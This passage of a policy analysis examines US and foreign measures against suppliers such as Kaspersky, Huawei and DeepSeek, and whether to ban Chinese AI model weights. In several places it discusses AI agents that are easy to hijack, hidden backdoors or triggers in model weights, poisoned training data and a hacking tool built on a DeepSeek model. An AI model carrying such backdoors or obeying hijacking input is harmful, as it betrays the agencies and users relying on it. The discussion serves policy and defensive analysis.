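DHS gave three main reasons: antivirus software can read nearly every file on a computer, some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and Russian law allowed the state to demand the company's help. These reasons suggest that Russia could use Kaspersky's software for spying. DHS didn't have to show that Russia had done so through any agency's computers.

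The directive did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Congress went further in December 2017 with Section 1634 of that year's defence law, which forbids agencies to use anything that Kaspersky wholly or partly developed. DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 25-23*, which sets out the department's current purchasing rules, still lists this ban. Kaspersky sued, but a federal appeals court ruled against it in November 2018, holding that Congress had acted to protect government networks and not to punish the company.

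Private customers could keep buying Kaspersky's products until the Commerce Department prohibited sales in 2024. The prohibition also stopped Kaspersky from sending updates to American customers after 29 September that year. Shortly before the deadline, Kaspersky used its access to replace its antivirus program on many of their computers with UltraAV, another company's program. Some customers said they hadn't expected it. Kaspersky presented the replacement as a way to keep customers protected, but it also demonstrated the power over their computers that had worried DHS.

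Stopping updates makes antivirus software much less useful, because it soon fails to recognise new malware. An open-weight model doesn't need updates to keep working. A similar prohibition against a model developer could keep Americans from getting new versions, but it wouldn't affect the weights they already had.

### Huawei, ZTE and the cost of removal

The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China say mostly small, rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked.

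Section 889 of a 2018 defence law restricted the equipment in two stages. From August 2019, federal agencies could no longer buy it. From August 2020, they also could not contract with companies that used it as an important part of their own systems, even if the contract had nothing to do with telecommunications. A firm that sold office chairs to the government therefore had to check its own network for Huawei equipment. Through this second stage, a purchasing rule influences private companies that the government has no power to command directly.

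Carriers that didn't sell to the government could keep their equipment, so in 2020 Congress created a separate programme to pay for its removal. Congress set aside $1.9 billion, but the carriers' approved costs were about $5 billion. For years they could claim only around 40 percent of that, and some delayed the work or warned that they couldn't finish it. Congress agreed to cover the shortfall in December 2024, twelve years after the intelligence committee's warning.

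Britain banned Huawei from its 5G networks because it no longer trusted its ability to audit the company's products. Examiners in Banbury had spent a decade inspecting them and had found bad engineering but no spying. In 2020, new American sanctions cut Huawei off from many of its usual chips. The National Cyber Security Centre advised that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk in products built with unfamiliar replacements, and the government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

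### The 2018 supply-chain act

Directives and laws aimed at single companies are slow to arrange. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a standing procedure instead. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, made up of officials from several agencies, can recommend excluding a supplier. The supplier normally gets 30 days to object. DHS can then issue an exclusion and removal order for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. Agencies under the order must stop buying the supplier's products and remove those they already use. The supplier can challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

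The act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone *may* sabotage a product, add an unwanted function or extract data. The government therefore needs evidence of a realistic danger but doesn't need to find an implant.

The first public order came only in September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software, from intelligence agencies' purchases and from certain classified systems. The public notice did not include the evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the government had found something in the software or was worried about the people behind it. Nothing in the order would help Acronis's private customers decide whether to keep using its software.

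The act also applies to American suppliers. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that a federal appeals court relied on a broad reading of the act to uphold the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. Law360 adds that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the department. If so, an order under this act is weaker evidence that a product is technically unsafe than it might seem.

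### The DeepSeek order

DHS used the act against an AI developer in Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, which requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order, with a release date of 24 July 2026. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on 20 October as document 2026-21447. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the order and its public notice.

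The order requires agencies to immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and to take those companies' products off approved lists and online purchasing sites. Agencies must also remove any DeepSeek products they already have, or ask for an exception. The order does not cover national security systems or systems for certain highly classified information.

An agency that wants an exception has to apply in writing within 60 days and give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on mission-critical work. It should also propose other ways to reduce the risk. CISA then approves or rejects the request. The notice doesn't give a start date for the 60 days. If they started on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order. Agencies had presumably received it by then, but a contractor that learned of it in October would have been too late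 to ask an agency to apply on its behalf.

Until the products are gone, DHS encourages agencies to monitor network traffic, log activity, control data leaving their systems and flag anything unusual. These steps would help an agency find DeepSeek's app on an employee's phone, but would probably miss a DeepSeek model on a contractor's server because the model can run without contacting DeepSeek.

The order doesn't affect private businesses or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). A company such as Airbnb or DoorDash could legally keep using DeepSeek's weights to serve its customers.

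#### Which reasons concern the weights

DHS supported the order with several kinds of risk, and most of them concern DeepSeek's hosted service:

| Risk stated in the order | What it concerns | Does it apply to weights on an agency's own isolated server? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China | Hosted data | No |
| Opening an account collects personal data and may "fingerprint" the user | Hosted data | No |
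| Prompts may carry sensitive data to China | Hosted data | No |
| The iPhone app has several critical vulnerabilities | The app | No |
| Chinese law gives the state wide access to companies' infrastructure | Chinese law | Only indirectly, if the state made DeepSeek alter a model before release |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Weights and loader code | Yes |

A government has good reason to stop its employees from typing sensitive material into a hosted service that stores it in China, even without proof that Chinese intelligence has read anyone's prompts.

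The order's argument against the weights is a single sentence about what the models "may contain", which could be said of any model from any developer. Bot Mutiny mentions three sources from the order's footnotes: DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and NowSecure's analysis of the iPhone app. None of these is a security test of the weights. Malware would most likely be in the loader code, which an auditor can read.

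Better evidence about the weights was available from CAISI, which had found that agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were far easier to hijack than agents using American frontier models. That is a good reason to keep the model away from government email, whether or not DeepSeek intended the weakness. Citing this finding, unlike giving a general warning about malware, would also have given DeepSeek a clear standard to meet with a later model.

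#### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The order also covers third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies could read this phrase to cover only a few products or a large part of the software they buy.

If a contractor runs DeepSeek-R1 on a server in Virginia and sells agencies a chatbot based on it, the order almost certainly covers the chatbot, even though the agencies' prompts never go to China.

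A company might instead train an American model on answers written by R1. The resulting model contains none of DeepSeek's weights, but there is a security argument for covering it, because the Llama model that CrowdStrike tested seems to have picked up R1's weakness this way.

Suppose an American firm sells an agency a payroll program, and one of the firm's programmers used a coding assistant running on a DeepSeek model. The program contains no AI, but the firm developed it using DeepSeek. If the order covers this program, agencies would have to ask every software supplier which assistants its programmers had used, possibly for years past. If it doesn't, a subtle security hole introduced by the assistant could remain in the payroll program after the agency had removed every DeepSeek model.

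A narrow reading, covering only products that run a DeepSeek model or one derived from it, would be easier to enforce, but agencies would still often depend on suppliers to tell them the truth. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes third-party versions as a major tracking challenge.

#### China's response

China's foreign ministry objected to the order on the day the Federal Register published it. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) quotes spokesperson Mao Ning as opposing the "overstretching" of national security and promising to protect Chinese companies' "legitimate rights and interests".

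Her statement did not address any of the specific risks. The complaint is somewhat justified for the sentence on malware, for which DHS offered little support, but hardly at all for the rules on hosted data. China would also be unlikely to let its officials enter government information into a chatbot run from California.

### Other governments' measures against DeepSeek

Most governments acted earlier than DHS and targeted the app. American states were among the first to act. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes bans on government devices in Texas, New York and Virginia, all in place by 11 February 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, cited concerns about foreign surveillance and censorship. The states decided within weeks, and the federal order came a year and a half later.

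Congress restricted DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' national security systems in December 2025. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, summarises a provision of this kind. The provision bans "the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service" from those systems and requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removing it, including from systems that contractors run. It allows exceptions for national security work and research if users take steps to reduce the risk. Read literally, the ban covers DeepSeek's app and services but not a copy of its weights running on separate software.

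South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times. The country's privacy regulator also got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app there. The regulator found that the app had sent users' prompts and device data to Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud service, without properly informing them. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned in April. The regulator's action was much smaller than a ban, but it changed what the app did for every user in the country, and the regulator could check whether DeepSeek had complied.

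European governments mostly used privacy law. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company gave what the authority called completely insufficient answers about its practices. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing DeepSeek's app from their German stores because it unlawfully sent personal data to China.

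In July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's apps, websites and programming interfaces, but exempted open models that an organisation ran locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers, as long as their code was open to inspection. This distinction fits the evidence better than the American order does. The weights could still contain a trigger, so the exemption suits an internal chatbot better than an agent that can send email or change files.

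### Proposals to cover all Chinese models

An order against one developer doesn't affect the others. An agency that replaced DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen would comply with the DHS order, though Alibaba is subject to the same Chinese laws.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, wants a broader ban. In Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he praises the order and says his No Adversarial AI Act would keep all AI models from "foreign adversary" countries out of federal systems. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. The version introduced in 2025 would have the Federal Acquisition Security Council keep a public list of such models, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Contractors would find a public list easier to follow than separate orders, but someone would have to keep adding derivative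 models under their new names.

The committees' November 2026 report covers more than government use. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation examined where Chinese models came from, how their developers had trained them, and whether American companies had good alternatives. Smalley reported that the committees recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the government to support American open models, share information about threats and work with allies.

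A ban on using certain AI models in federal contract work would resemble the second stage of Section 889 if it covered contractors' internal use as well as the products they sell. A construction company with one federal contract might then have to find out which model its recruitment software uses to sort job applications. The company could inspect its offices for Huawei routers, but its software supplier might not know, or want to reveal, which model it had built on.

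### How the measures compare

| Measure | Evidence behind it | Whom it binds | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's suspensions | Researchers' public reports | Amazon's own store | Stopped sales within days, but for less than a week in 2017 |
| FTC order on BLU | BLU's promises, set against its phones' behaviour | BLU and its president | Regular assessments until 2038, though Sophos later found Keenadu on BLU devices |
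| Kaspersky directive and law | The software's access, and Russian law and ties | Federal agencies | Removal from government, while private sales continued until 2024 |
| Section 889 | Congress's judgement of the companies | Agencies and their contractors | Pressure on contractors to drop the equipment, but not on other carriers |
| Acronis order | Not public | Intelligence agencies and users of certain classified systems | No public account of removals |
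| South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek's app | Data the app sent | DeepSeek | A change in what the app sent |
| DeepSeek order | Mostly the hosted service and Chinese law | Civilian agencies and, indirectly, their suppliers | Too recent to judge |

The FTC and South Korea's privacy regulator acted on what a product had done, and they could ask for a specific change. The American procurement bans depend much more on what a supplier might do. They can be used against a danger that no test can detect, but an innocent supplier has no obvious way to get off the list. Kaspersky's offer of source-code reviews, for example, didn't prevent the 2024 prohibition.

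### Whether to ban Chinese weights

The best argument for a ban is that audits can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor. If a clean test result is only weak evidence of safety, the buyer has to rely on what it knows about the supplier, including which government can give that supplier orders. A developer in Hangzhou may be unable to refuse a demand from Chinese intelligence, however honest its engineers are. Tests of a model's behavior don't measure this difference between suppliers.

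But no audit can rule out a backdoor in an American model either, so the limits of testing justify a ban only if Chinese models are more dangerous than the ones that would replace them. A buyer can make the comparison explicit. Let p be the chance that the Chinese model has a harmful backdoor that someone uses, q the same chance for the replacement, L the loss this would cause and C the extra cost of the replacement. A ban pays for itself if

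(p − q) × L > C.

Suppose the replacement costs an agency $1 million more. If the model helps run a power grid and a backdoor could cause $500 million in damage, the ban is worthwhile if the Chinese model is at least 0.2 percentage points more likely than its replacement to cause that damage. If the model answers questions about office parking and the worst loss is $2 million, the difference would have to be at least 50 percentage points. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the probabilities for any real model, but they show that a small suspicion can justify a ban for dangerous uses without justifying one everywhere.

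#### Is early removal cheaper?

The House committees add that waiting is expensive, and Huawei's example supports them. They write that the response "came far too late" both for Huawei and for DJI, the Chinese drone maker, whose products had spread to police departments, farmers and power companies by the time the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

Removing a model is easier than the comparison with Huawei suggests. Carriers had to buy new equipment and send people to install it on towers. A company can often switch models by changing some settings, though it then has to repeat its tests, rewrite its prompts and redo any fine-tuning. That work can take months, as the committees estimate, but it is unlikely to cost a comparable group of companies anything near $5 billion. DoorDash's use of so many Chinese model families suggests that its engineers were used to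 switching between them.

Finding banned models may cost more than replacing them. A derivative that has passed through three companies under three names can stay in a product long after everyone believes it has been removed. Companies therefore have good reason to start keeping records now, which they could do without a ban.

The committees also warn of commercial dependence. Some new Chinese licences require large users to negotiate separate terms, and China has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Companies that rely on a better free model every few months could suffer if the releases stopped. They would still have the weights they had already downloaded, so the harm would come more slowly than if a telecoms supplier refused to provide spare parts.

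#### Origin as a guide to behaviour

A model's country of origin is a poor guide to how it behaves. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack, but GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) resisted every public attack. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to companies the government considers a security concern, so a rule based on reputation would probably have treated Z.ai as the riskier developer. A rule against Chinese developers also wouldn't have stopped anyone from downloading the fake OpenAI release on Hugging Face.

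An origin rule is also easy to bypass, sometimes by accident. An agency could refuse Moonshot AI's models and then get a derivative of one inside Cursor. A strict rule may make this harder to detect, because it gives suppliers another reason not to disclose their base models.

Some attacks don't depend on what the victim buys. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees treat the break-ins as an early warning about Chinese AI, and it is a serious one, but banning DeepSeek inside the banks would not have helped them because the attacker chose the model.

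#### Cost and the neglect of other models

Technology executives including Brian Armstrong of Coinbase and Flo Crivello of Lindy have publicly promoted Chinese models as a way to save money, according to Slashdot. An aide told reporters that the House committees were examining how to avoid forcing Americans to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap Chinese ones. Without a competitive alternative, a broad ban would lead some companies to pay more and others to hide which models they use.

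A ban could also lead buyers to examine the permitted models less carefully. An agency that has removed all Chinese models may think it has dealt with the risk of backdoors, but an American developer can also unknowingly train on poisoned data or fail to notice a dishonest employee. After all, the text message leak that Soltani found in 2011 was on phones from an American carrier.

The government could reduce this danger by setting the same conditions for all models in sensitive uses, such as a known base model, a fixed and tested version, limited access to tools and human review of important actions. It could then set stricter conditions for a supplier exposed to a foreign government, or refuse the supplier's model where the possible damage is very large. This would take more work than a list of banned companies, because someone at each agency would have to know what every model was allowed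 to do.

For DeepSeek, the published evidence supports banning the hosted service completely in government and keeping the models that CAISI found easy to hijack out of agents with access to email, files or login details. It doesn't support treating a copy of the weights like the app if the copy runs on an isolated machine, has no tools and makes no sensitive decisions. The DHS order treats the two the same and leaves each agency to argue for an exception.
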